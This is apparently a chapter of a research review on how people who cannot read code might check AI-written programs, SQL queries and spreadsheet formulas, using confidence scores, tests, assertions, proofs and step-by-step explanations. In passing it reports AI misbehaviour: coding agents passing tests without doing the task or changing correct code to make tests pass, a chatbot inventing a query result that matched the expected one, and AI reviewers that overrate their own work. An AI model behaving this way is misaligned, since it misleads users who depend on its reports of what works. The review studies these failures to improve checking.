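A score can come from the model's own probabilities. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. These probabilities reflect how expected each token is, not whether the finished program works. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes two programs for a task that required comparing every pair of items in a list. One did so, but the other compared only neighbouring items and was wrong. The model was about equally confident in both.

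Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 measures of uncertainty on four small open models. They calculated how often each measure would rank a failing program as riskier than a passing one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The best measure for each model and set of tasks did so only 60% to 70% of the time, and it was not always the same measure.

Researchers can rescale a model's confidence scores to match its past success rates. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that scores for small parts of a change can be calibrated better than one score for the whole. But when Rathnasuriya and Yang rescaled their scores, the new scores predicted little more than the model's overall pass rate did, so they were accurate on average but little help in finding the bad programs.

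Non-programmers can also ask an AI directly whether the code is correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. Another agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a second version, the reviewer had to look for bugs first. The last two columns show how often a correct solution got a higher estimate than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

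| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Correct solution rated higher | Same, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The ordinary reviewers expected at least twice as many successes as there were, and their estimates barely separated good solutions from bad ones. When reviewers looked for bugs first, the share of wrong solutions given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. The other two models became somewhat better at telling good solutions from bad ones, but that could be due to chance.

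In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would leave out the new information, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix was wrong. A non-programmer may therefore learn more by asking "What bugs can you find?" than "Is this correct?" The reviewers could read the code but not run it. Newer models have also replaced all three, so the exact gaps are probably out of date.

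### Marking the doubtful parts

A single score does not show where a fault might be, so some tools highlight the parts of the code that are most in doubt. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing those parts. The 30 participants worked at a large technology company and had experience with Python. They corrected three faulty programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers varied which program had which highlights.

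The researchers had identified the likely edits by first asking other programmers to correct the same code. Six people worked on each program, and the researchers highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
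| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted, but the speedup over no highlights was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit.

One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer. The likely-edit version highlighted only that zero, while the low-probability version highlighted correct, ordinary words such as "if" and "return". A model may give a token a low probability just because several continuations would be good, as when it names a new variable.

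Even the better highlights could mislead. Deleting the extra zero made the program pass all the tests the participants had, but it still failed in one special case the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people who saw the zero highlighted submitted this incomplete fix, about the same share as in the other groups. They did so sooner on average, which may indicate overreliance, but the numbers are too small to tell.

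The experiment probably overstates how well such highlights would work in practice, because people had already corrected the same three programs, while a real tool would have to predict edits to new code. Highlights also don't explain what is wrong, and one participant could not tell whether to delete the highlighted code or add to it. *HiLDe* (2025), a later tool for programmers, therefore adds explanations and alternatives to the parts it highlights.

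No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such highlights with non-programmers. Highlighted code would barely help the shop owner, who could not judge it, but highlights in a plain-language description of the program might be more useful.

### Explanations, trust and agreement

Gao and colleagues also studied how explanations affect trust in an AI's claims. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting nine changes to Python programs. Participants saw only the recommendation for three of the changes. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons, and for the last three, they saw the reasons and detailed explanations linked to highlighted code. About half of the participants were professional developers, and many of the rest were students.

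| What came with the recommendation | Average trust (1 to 5) | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.41 | 67% |
| Reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants trusted the AI significantly more with the fullest explanations than with none, but they followed its advice most often when they saw only the reasons. Reported trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. Because of a software error in the study, some changes appeared more often with one kind of explanation than another, which could account for part of the differences.

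The experiment cannot show whether explanations improved anyone's judgement, because the AI's advice always matched what the project's maintainers had decided. It measured how often people followed good advice, but not how often they would follow bad advice, so it does not give a likelihood ratio.

The most detailed explanations may have encouraged closer scrutiny, since only people who saw them commented that they doubted the AI's reasoning. But the experiment included only good advice, so this scrutiny could only lead people to reject good advice. One participant who saw the detailed explanations followed the AI "based mainly on a gut feeling", but would have liked to run and test the code.

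## Judging by tests: programmers shown AI-written assertions

Coding agents can write and run tests themselves, so a non-programmer who asks whether a program works may hear that all the tests passed. A test of the repair shop's monthly report could look like this in Python:

```
bookings = [("paid", 40), ("paid", 25), ("refunded", 30)]
total = monthly_takings(bookings)
assert total == 65
```

The first line defines three made-up bookings, the second runs the report on them, and the third is an assertion. The right answer is 65, because the shop refunded the $30. If the report counts the refund as income, it returns 95 and the assertion raises an error.

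A "tests passed" message means that no assertion raised an error on the inputs tried. The report may still be wrong for other bookings, and 65 may have been the wrong figure to expect. The message also doesn't show how strict the assertions were. If the third line were "assert total > 0", a report that returned 95 would pass too.

The test above compares one result with one expected answer, which Anthropic calls the most common approach to testing code. An assertion can also state a rule that should hold for every input, for example that the takings never exceed the sum of all bookings. Programmers call a rule about a function's result a postcondition. It can serve as a partial oracle for thousands of cases, meaning that it can catch some wrong results but not all. Anthropic had an agent infer and test general rules like these, and found bugs in widely used Python packages such as NumPy.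 But a rule can be wrong, so staff checked the agent's findings by hand before reporting them.

### What 86 programmers made of AI-written rules

Kaufman and colleagues measured how well people judge AI-written assertions. All 86 participants could read Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each saw a series of short functions, each with a plain-language description and a postcondition written by an older OpenAI model. They had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the postcondition described it correctly.

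An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error on at least one correct result. An assertion that accepted every correct result but also some wrong ones counted as correct but incomplete. Accepting an incorrect assertion can break a working program, because an agent may change correct code to make the tests pass.

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accurately | 74% | 49% |
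| Average time when judged accurately | 103 s | 123 s |
| Average time when misjudged | 108 s | 97 s |

Participants accepted incorrect assertions about as often as they rejected them. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it accurately. They took longer to reject an incorrect assertion than to accept one. Programming experience, skill in Python and practice in writing assertions did not predict accuracy.

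Participants also rated how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch, so they were a poor guide to whether a particular assertion was too weak.

The widest gap came from a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. Suppose the shop owner wants the names of customers who came in both March and April:

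| | Names |
|---|---|
| March | Ana, Ana, Ben |
| April | Ana, Carl |
| Correct result | Ana |
| Result the incorrect assertion expects | Ana, Ana |

The incorrect assertion computes its own answer by keeping every name in the first list that also appears in the second. Ana is in the first list twice, so the assertion keeps her twice and then fails the correct result because the two don't match. One part of the assertion appears to handle repeats, but it counts how often a name appears in the result, not in the March list.

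Repeated values also caused trouble in a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. An AI-written assertion for it compared only numbers with different values, so it missed identical numbers, which have a distance of zero. Only 18% of participants rejected the incorrect assertion for this function, while 77% accepted the correct one. The pattern was reversed for a function about matching brackets, where most participants rejected the correct assertion. Each percentage comes from roughly a dozen people, so some of the extremes may be due to chance.

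Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud about five of the functions. When these programmers thought an assertion was wrong, they often worked through an example that broke it (18 of 29 cases), but usually to confirm a suspicion. They did better when they could compare the assertion with the description one condition at a time and notice, for instance, that a requirement for whole numbers was missing. The repeated name is harder to find this way because every condition seems to be there. Seven of the 12 judgements that involved intuition were wrong.

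### What the comments added

Some of the assertions in the main experiment came with a plain-language comment. There were five conditions:

| Comment | How it related to the assertion |
|---|---|
| Exact | Required the same things |
| Over-specified | Added a requirement |
| Under-specified | Left out a requirement |
| Incorrect | Added one requirement and left out another |
| None | – |

The under-specified comment for the function with two lists included the requirements that the result be sorted and contain only shared items, but omitted the requirement that it have no repeats.

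Comments, even exact ones, did not improve accuracy overall, although people spent longer on assertions that had them. With under-specified comments, participants were significantly less accurate than with exact comments, and significantly more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). They were also less accurate than with no comment (54% against 63%), but Kaufman and colleagues present that difference only as an observation. They report no comparable harm from the other two kinds of poor comment. A chatbot's short summary of its tests could easily be under-specified, since it has to leave something out.

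### How much acceptance is worth

Participants accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones:

**likelihood ratio = 0.74 / 0.51 ≈ 1.45**

Half of the assertions in the corpus were incorrect, probably a far larger share than a current model would produce. Suppose 100 of 1,000 assertions are incorrect and programmers judge them as they did in the experiment.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
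|---|---|---|
| 900 correct assertions | 666 | 234 |
| 100 incorrect assertions | 51 | 49 |

Of the 717 accepted assertions, 51 are incorrect. The review reduces the share of incorrect assertions from 10% to 7%, but the programmers reject almost five correct assertions for every incorrect one. In practice, programmers who rarely see an incorrect assertion might reject fewer of both kinds.

Non-programmers shown the same assertions would probably do worse because they could not follow the code, so 1.45 is a reasonable upper bound for assertions written as code. They might do better with plain examples of what a program should return. The owner can see without knowing Python that a list of returning customers should include Ana once.

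Some evidence suggests that examples are easier to judge than code. Zi and colleagues tested near-novices, who worked out results correctly more often from a plain description than from code. They still made many mistakes, but they had to produce the results themselves rather than approve or reject results they were shown. An example covers only one case, so someone has to choose one that exposes the fault.

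### When one AI writes the program and the tests

The lack of independence that Wang and colleagues warn about can hide a mistake in the shop's report. Suppose the AI interprets "takings" as everything customers paid, including money the shop later refunded. It writes a report that gives 95 for the three bookings and a test that expects 95. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the report.

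If correct programs always pass and independently written tests catch 80% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio for "tests passed" is 1 / 0.20 = 5. But if half of the wrong programs come from a misunderstanding that is also built into the tests, all of that half pass, along with 20% of the other half. In total, 60% of wrong programs pass, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1 / 0.60, or about 1.7.

Tests can also be too weak to catch much. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Their process was much more careful than vibe coding. Agents listed each manual's features and turned the list into tests before writing any code, and they added public tests where these existed. Other agents audited the finished code, and a person settled questions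 that the manual left open.

One of the ten programs, *less*, displays text files a screen at a time and has many optional settings. The agents' version accepted eleven of these settings but ignored them. Four audits missed this fault, and 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed despite it. Some tests checked only that the program accepted a setting, not that the setting had any effect. A similar test of the shop's page would check that customers can click "cancel", but not that the booking disappears.

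Another program, *make*, assembles software from its source code. The agents' version passed all the tests they had written and more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple program. Shafique and colleagues found what was missing by using it to build real software, including the core of the Linux operating system and 17 other packages. Fixing it took about another week. The shop owner could similarly run last year's bookings through the new report and compare the results with the shop's settled accounts.

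The audits also show the limits of a second AI's opinion. In one audit of the search program *grep*, the AI objected to a behavior that the manual allowed, and an agent changed it. In the next audit, the AI reread the manual and reversed the change. Four audits, the agents' tests and the public tests all missed another fault in *grep*, a missing option. Coding agents also sometimes pass tests without doing the task.

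The finished programs were not necessarily bad. Shafique and colleagues tested them and the human-written originals by fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or altered input. They found five distinct failures in the AI-written versions and 19 in the originals. But fuzzing counted a program as failing only if it crashed or stopped responding, so it would miss a report that wrongly adds refunds. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such faults, which it calls logic bugs, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

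### Approving example results

One way to make tests more independent is to have the user decide the right results. TiCoder, a research tool first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), has the user judge example results before it shows any code.

The user first describes a function in ordinary language. An AI writes a number of candidate programs and a number of tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then looks for the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail:

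**score = size of smaller group / size of larger group**

Suppose the AI has written ten versions of the shop's report. For the three bookings above, six return 65 and four return 95. A test that expects 65 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. TiCoder shows the owner this test, and the owner answers whether 65 is right. A "yes" eliminates the four programs that return 95, and a "no" eliminates the six that return 65. If the owner replies that the example makes no sense, all ten remain. In one version of the tool, a user who rejects a result can supply the right one. After a few questions, TiCoder returns the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the AI's tests they pass, along with the tests the user approved.

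The user therefore doesn't have to think of the awkward case. The programmers who thought aloud seldom came up with one unless they were already suspicious. But TiCoder finds such cases only where the candidate programs disagree. If all ten versions count refunds as income, a test about refunds puts them all in one group and scores zero. The owner is then unlikely to see the question that would have exposed the mistake.

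Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method with 15 programmers. In each of three tasks, participants had to pick the correct program from five candidates or say that none was correct. GPT-3.5 had written the four wrong ones. Participants did one task without questions from the tool, approved or rejected two example results in another, and supplied the two results themselves in the remaining one.

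| | No questions | Approve or reject results | Supply results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Approving or rejecting results made participants significantly more accurate than being asked no questions. The improvement from supplying results was not statistically significant. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported workload, and neither significantly changed the time taken.

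One task shows why supplying a result may be harder than judging one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Some people might also have approved 3 if the tool had suggested it. But in another task, both suggested results were wrong, and everyone rejected them.

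If a user approves a wrong result or rejects a right one, TiCoder eliminates every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a question.

The experiment does not show that approving examples is enough for someone who cannot read code. Participants could read and run the remaining programs before choosing one. The researchers had also picked examples that eliminated one or two wrong candidates, so even a guess among the remaining programs was more likely to be correct. A non-programmer would have to rely on TiCoder's ranking to make the final choice.

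Fakhoury and colleagues tested that ranking on two standard sets of programming problems, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set, GPT-4-turbo's programs were correct 63% of the time without questions. TiCoder's top choice was correct 78% of the time after one yes-or-no question and 81% after five. The paper reports an average gain of 46 percentage points across all models when the user supplies results, but its detailed figures average about 33. Real users would make mistakes, and newer models probably have less to gain on such short problems.

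Giving the AI an example in the request was less effective than using one to eliminate programs. On the same problems, another version of GPT-4 got 65% right when the request included a test, compared with 76% after one TiCoder question. TiCoder chose its question to separate the candidate programs, which may explain part of the difference. An AI can also write a program that fails an example in its instructions, whereas TiCoder discards any program that fails an approved test.

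Kaufman and colleagues name two later proposals. Lahiri, one of TiCoder's designers, argued in 2026 that AI should turn people's intentions into tests, assertions and formal specifications for them to review. Prasad and colleagues propose a framework to help developers reason about such material. Both proposals depend on people judging the material well, and little research has examined whether they can. FlowCheck, which a later section covers, lets people state rules by clicking on an app instead of writing them.

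### Machine-checked proof

Even a good set of tests leaves most inputs untried, but a formal proof can cover them all. The proof starts from a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and shows step by step that the program satisfies it for every input the statement covers. A small program called a proof checker verifies the steps. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* explains that if a program does not satisfy its specification, a proof of that can provide a counterexample, a specific input on which the program goes wrong. A non-programmer might be able to judge the counterexample like any other example.

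Proofs suit AI well because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A non-programmer can rely on a checked proof without reading it if the specification is right.

Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, so Claude did not have to work out what each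 library was for.

The guarantees are correspondingly narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 chosen starting points in the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion. The shop's report could avoid all these failures and still count refunds as income.

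A proof can also show that a program gives the right results if someone has stated what those results are. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. No published standard defines the repair shop's takings, so the owner would have to supply a definition or approve one the AI wrote.

Checking a specification can be a large job in itself. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The checker cannot verify that those 26,000 lines describe the right properties or the real processor. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance.

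*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells verification services, so they have an interest in the argument, but the Signal project supports it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many things, and that verified systems can still have bugs.

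If the specification for the shop's report defined takings as the sum of all payments received, an AI could correctly prove that the report meets it, but the owner would still have to notice that the definition ignores refunds. If the definition were written as a formula, it would pose the same difficulty as the assertions in Kaufman's experiment. It would be easier to judge alongside an example in which the shop refunds $30 but the report still counts that money as takings.

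## Helping people check database queries they cannot read

Several tools use plain descriptions and small examples to help people check database queries. A database stores records in tables, and programs request those records in a language called SQL. An AI can now turn an ordinary question into an SQL query, run it and show the answer, but someone who cannot read SQL has only the question and the answer to judge the query by.

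### A query that answers a different question

Suppose the repair shop's database has this table of repairs:

| Customer | Month | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | March | $40 |
| Ana | March | $35 |
| Ben | March | $60 |
| Carl | April | $90 |

The owner asks, "Which customer spent the most in March?" and the AI writes this query:

```
SELECT customer
FROM repairs
WHERE month = 'March'
ORDER BY price DESC
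LIMIT 1
```

FROM names the table, and WHERE keeps only the March repairs. ORDER BY sorts those by price, highest first. LIMIT 1 keeps the top row, and SELECT takes the customer's name from it. The query returns Ben because he had the most expensive single repair, but Ana spent $75 on two repairs and Ben spent $60. To answer the owner's question, the query would have to group the repairs by customer and add up each group's prices before sorting.

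The mistake is easy to see in a table of four rows, but if the table had four thousand, the owner would see only a familiar name and no error message. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues call such results "deceptive failures" in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*.

Wrong queries that run normally and return a plausible result are common even among people who know SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, had ten SQL-literate professionals and graduate students answer 12 questions each with a system based on GPT-4o. Of their 65 wrong answers, 34 came from such queries. For the question "How many authors are named Adam?", four of the ten submitted a query that also counted surnames such as Adams, which gave 39 instead of 21.

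A second AI may make the same mistake as the first. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared the wrong queries of four AI systems. Asked how many games all students had played, all four counted the entries in a table instead of adding up the games. The best system, which used GPT-4, wrote 304 wrong queries, and 92% of them were for questions that at least one other system also got wrong. But the systems often made different kinds of mistakes on the same question, so a disagreement between two AIs could still be a useful warning.

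### Ways to expose the mistake

The table shows what four kinds of help might reveal about the shop's query.

| Help | What the owner would see | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| The query turned back into a question | "Which customer had the most expensive repair in March?" | This is not what the owner asked |
| Steps in plain language | Keep the March repairs, sort them by price, take the first, return the customer | No step adds up each customer's repairs |
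| The result after each step | Ana $40, Ana $35 and Ben $60 after the first step | Ana appears twice, and her total is higher |
| A small sample of the data | A few repairs and the query's answer for them | The owner can work out the right answer by hand |

Each of these can fail. The restated question might read "Which customer paid the most in March?", which hides the difference. The steps expose the mistake only if the owner notices that one is missing. In a busy month, the result after the first step could have hundreds of rows. If the sample included only one of Ana's repairs, Ben would be the right answer for that sample.

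A sample is more useful if the owner can change it. If the owner raised the price of Ana's second repair from $35 to $55, her total would rise to $95, but the query would still return Ben. Stanford's *Writing Debug Tables* teaches students to do a similar check on paper by listing the rows and crossing out those that each part of the query removes.

### Turning the query back into a question

*IntelliExplain* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) tested a tool that used GPT-3.5 to turn each SQL query into a question worded much like the user's own. People compared the two questions and described any problem in ordinary language. The AI then rewrote the query, so they didn't have to edit the code themselves.

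The 20 participants were undergraduates, 18 of whom had no experience with SQL. Ten used an ordinary chat with GPT-3.5, and ten used IntelliExplain, which also showed them the query's result. Everyone had up to five minutes for each of ten questions that GPT-3.5 had initially answered with a wrong query. The chat group ended up with a correct query 10% of the time, and the IntelliExplain group 22%. The IntelliExplain group was also faster, averaging 90 seconds per question compared with 148 for the chat group. The improvement in success rate is uncertain because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the tool cannot do harm.

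In the chat group, most participants asked for a full explanation of the code, but half found the explanations too long or complex. Some asked the AI to simulate running the query, and it sometimes invented a result that matched the expected one. The restated questions were more reliable, as all ten accurately described their queries, but only five revealed the mistake. One of these five, for a question about left-handed winners of a tennis tournament, included the extra condition that their opponents were not left-handed.

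In the other five cases, a person could read an accurate restatement carefully and still have no reason to object, because a single sentence leaves out too much. Yan and colleagues checked 30 more restatements of wrong queries and again found that only about half revealed the mistake.

The same students also worked on short Python programs, for which IntelliExplain gave a longer description of the logic. The success rate was 26% with chat and 52% with IntelliExplain. But nearly all of the students had taken a Python course, and they had test cases with the expected results. Seven of the ten IntelliExplain users looked at the test results first and read the description when something didn't match. Because the test results already showed that the program was wrong, they needed the description mainly to find out why.

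### Finding a mistake without being able to repair it

Other tools show more of how a query works. *DIY* (Narechania and colleagues, 2021), short for "Debug-It-Yourself", presents a tool that explains a query step by step and runs it on a small sample of the data. The tool also links words in the user's question to parts of the query, and a menu lets the user replace a part that doesn't match. Narechania and colleagues observed 12 people using it. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng's summary, participants checked queries by inspecting the steps and editing the sample data, but some struggled with explanations of joins, which combine several tables.

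Ning and colleagues compared their own version of DIY with two other tools, SQLVis and MISP, and with plain editing. SQLVis draws a diagram of the tables and columns in a query. MISP is a chatbot that asks multiple-choice questions about parts of the query that may be wrong. With plain editing, participants saw the query and its result and had to change the SQL themselves.

The 26 participants came from a university community. Nine were novices who had never used SQL or did not know its syntax, ten had intermediate knowledge and seven were experienced. The participants had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as they could, and each query came with a randomly chosen form of help. All the queries were wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often people would reject a correct one.

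| | Plain editing | DIY | Diagram | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries repaired correctly | 55% | 56% | 60% | 53% |
| Average time for a correct repair | 110 s | 111 s | 116 s | 129 s |
| People who ranked it most useful | 7 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| How often novices used it when offered | – | 86% | 88% | 38% |
| How often experienced users did | – | 53% | 43% | 41% |

None of the tools made people significantly more accurate or faster overall. Ning and colleagues conclude that explanations and examples are more useful to non-experts, but they base this on what people preferred and chose to use. They do not report accuracy by level of experience, so it is unclear whether novices who relied on DIY repaired more queries.

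The comparison may also have been biased against the tools. When participants ignored the tool they were given, Ning and colleagues counted that query as plain editing. Experienced users ignored the tools most often, so the plain-editing figures probably include more of their work.

Most participants considered DIY effective for finding mistakes, but half said it was not useful for repairing them. Its menu could only replace one item with another, so the repair shop owner could swap the price column for a different column but could not add the missing step that totals each customer's repairs. DIY also gave participants little help in checking their repairs, and one said, "I did not trust my own edits". The chatbot sometimes introduced new mistakes while fixing old ones.

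### Steps that people can edit

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *SQLucid*, a tool that lists a query's steps in plain language. Clicking on a step shows the table at that point, and pointing at a column name highlights that column in the database. To repair the query, the user changes, adds or deletes a step in ordinary words, and a language model rewrites the matching part of the query.

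The shop owner could add the step "group the repairs by customer" and change the next step to "sort the groups by total price". SQLucid would then run the new query and describe it in the same way, so the owner could check the corrected query.

SQLucid uses fixed rules instead of a language model to describe a query, so the same query always gets the same description, and the description cannot include a step that the query lacks. SQLucid also runs each step on the whole database because DIY's samples had confused people when the results differed from those for the full data.

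Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with versions of DIY and MISP that had a similar design and the same underlying AI. Of the 30 university students who took part, 15 had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and five were fluent. Each student had ten minutes with each of the three tools to complete up to eight tasks. They could skip a task and decided for themselves when a query was right.

| | SQLucid | DIY | MISP |
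|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first query correct | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Completed tasks with a correct final query | 85% | 67% | 56% |
| Tasks completed in ten minutes | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Correct tasks, people new to SQL | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Correct tasks, fluent users | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the queries (1 to 7) | 6.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL did nearly as well as fluent users. The AI's first query was right only about half the time, so the participants must have found and repaired many mistakes. A rough estimate is

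**share of wrong queries repaired ≈ (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)**

For SQLucid this gives (0.85 − 0.48) / 0.52, or about 71%, compared with 37% for DIY and 10% for MISP. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the final accuracy leaves out tasks that people skipped or never reached, and the first query may have been wrong more often on those tasks.

We still can't calculate a likelihood ratio from the experiment, because Tian and colleagues do not report how often participants initially accepted or objected to right and wrong queries. A participant who spotted a mistake but could not repair it would count as a failure, which puts DIY at a disadvantage when comparing how well the tools help people find mistakes. Participants also rated their confidence only once for each tool, so we can't tell whether they felt less sure of the 15% of SQLucid answers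 that were wrong.

The AI behind all three tools dates from 2021, so its 48% success rate says little about current models.

### Why steps help more here

SQLucid's results are much more encouraging than those of Virk and Liu's marketing professionals, who missed serious flaws even in step-by-step explanations. The studies measured different things with different people, so their results cannot be compared directly, but differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap.

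An SQL query combines a few operations, such as keeping some rows, grouping them or sorting them. Each can be described in a short sentence with little technical vocabulary. But an open-ended analysis may depend on a random forest or a choice between error measures, which can be named in a short sentence but not explained in one. Joins are also harder to describe in everyday words, and their descriptions caused trouble for SQL users too.

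People can also look at the table after each step instead of imagining what the step does. This seems to matter less for accuracy than one might expect. In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues removed features from SQLucid and tested the versions with eight people, four of whom had never used SQL.

| | Tasks completed | Completed tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 4.9 | 82% |
| Steps and highlighting | 5.5 | 83% |
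| Steps and intermediate tables | 5.9 | 84% |
| All features | 6.4 | 84% |

The intermediate tables and highlighting helped people work faster and feel more confident but hardly changed their accuracy, so some of that confidence may be unjustified. The editable steps seem to have contributed most to accuracy. DIY also showed steps and intermediate results, though only for a sample of the data, and its users were much less accurate. Being able to say exactly what a step should do may be the more important difference. The same stepwise approach appears in AI agents for Excel.

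The questions in these experiments also had definite answers. They came from Spider, a standard collection of database questions, each with a reference query that defines the right result. Participants could check each step against the wording of the question. By contrast, Virk and Liu's participants had to judge whether an analysis should have considered holidays or the delayed effect of advertising, though the request mentioned neither.

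Real questions are often more ambiguous than those in Spider. For example, "Which customer spent the most?" does not specify whether to subtract refunds, and the owner would have to think of refunds before looking for them in SQLucid's steps.

People also need to know what the data contains. One of SQLucid's designers tried 100 tasks with it and got 89 right. Five of the failures came from misunderstandings, such as looking for citizens whose nationality was "French" when the database stored it as "France". The description of that query would look right to almost anyone who hadn't seen the data.

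## Helping spreadsheet users check formulas and agents

A spreadsheet formula is a small program, and people with no programming training have been writing formulas for decades. As with an SQL query, users see the result but not the calculation, because a cell shows its formula only when someone clicks on it. Researchers therefore began studying how people check spreadsheets long before AI could write them.

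### Errors before AI

In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) summarize research on spreadsheet errors by Raymond Panko and others since the 1990s. These researchers found that roughly 1% to 5% of formula cells are wrong, that inspection does not reliably find the errors, and that people often overestimate how accurate their spreadsheets are.

Even the lowest of these rates matters in a large sheet. If each formula had a 1% chance of being wrong, independent of the others, a sheet with 100 formulas would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one error. At 5% per formula, the chance would be over 99%.

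Thorne and Collins also sorted 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026 by cause. Wrong formulas or faulty logic caused 35 of them, more than any other category. In one well-known case, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90% of its GDP. Other researchers later found that an averaging formula in the original spreadsheet left out five countries because its range stopped too soon. The result didn't look wrong because the average of the remaining countries was still a plausible number. The collection covers only failures that became public, so it doesn't measure how common each cause is in everyday work.

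In 1998, Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and colleagues proposed a method called What You See Is What You Test. When users decide that a cell's value is right, they tick it. The spreadsheet then counts the parts of the formula that produced that value as tested, and colours the cell's border from red (untested) through purple to blue (fully tested).

Suppose the repair shop's spreadsheet calculates the income from each repair like this:

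```
=IF(status="refunded", 0, price)
```

The formula returns 0 for a refunded repair and the price for any other. It has three links to test: the status when the shop has refunded the repair, the status when it hasn't, and the price. The owner enters a paid repair of $40, sees 40 and ticks it. That covers two of the three links:

**share tested = links covered by a ticked value / all links = 2/3**

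The border turns purple as a reminder that some case is still untried. It turns blue only when the owner also tries a refunded repair and ticks the 0. The owner has to know the right answers but doesn't have to read the formula.

In an experiment published in 2000, computer science students who had the colours tested spreadsheets significantly more effectively and efficiently than students without them, and were less overconfident, despite having no training in the theory behind the method. But the colours cannot show that a formula is missing a rule. If the formula were "=price", it would have only one link, and ticking a single value of 40 would turn the border blue even though the formula ignores refunds.

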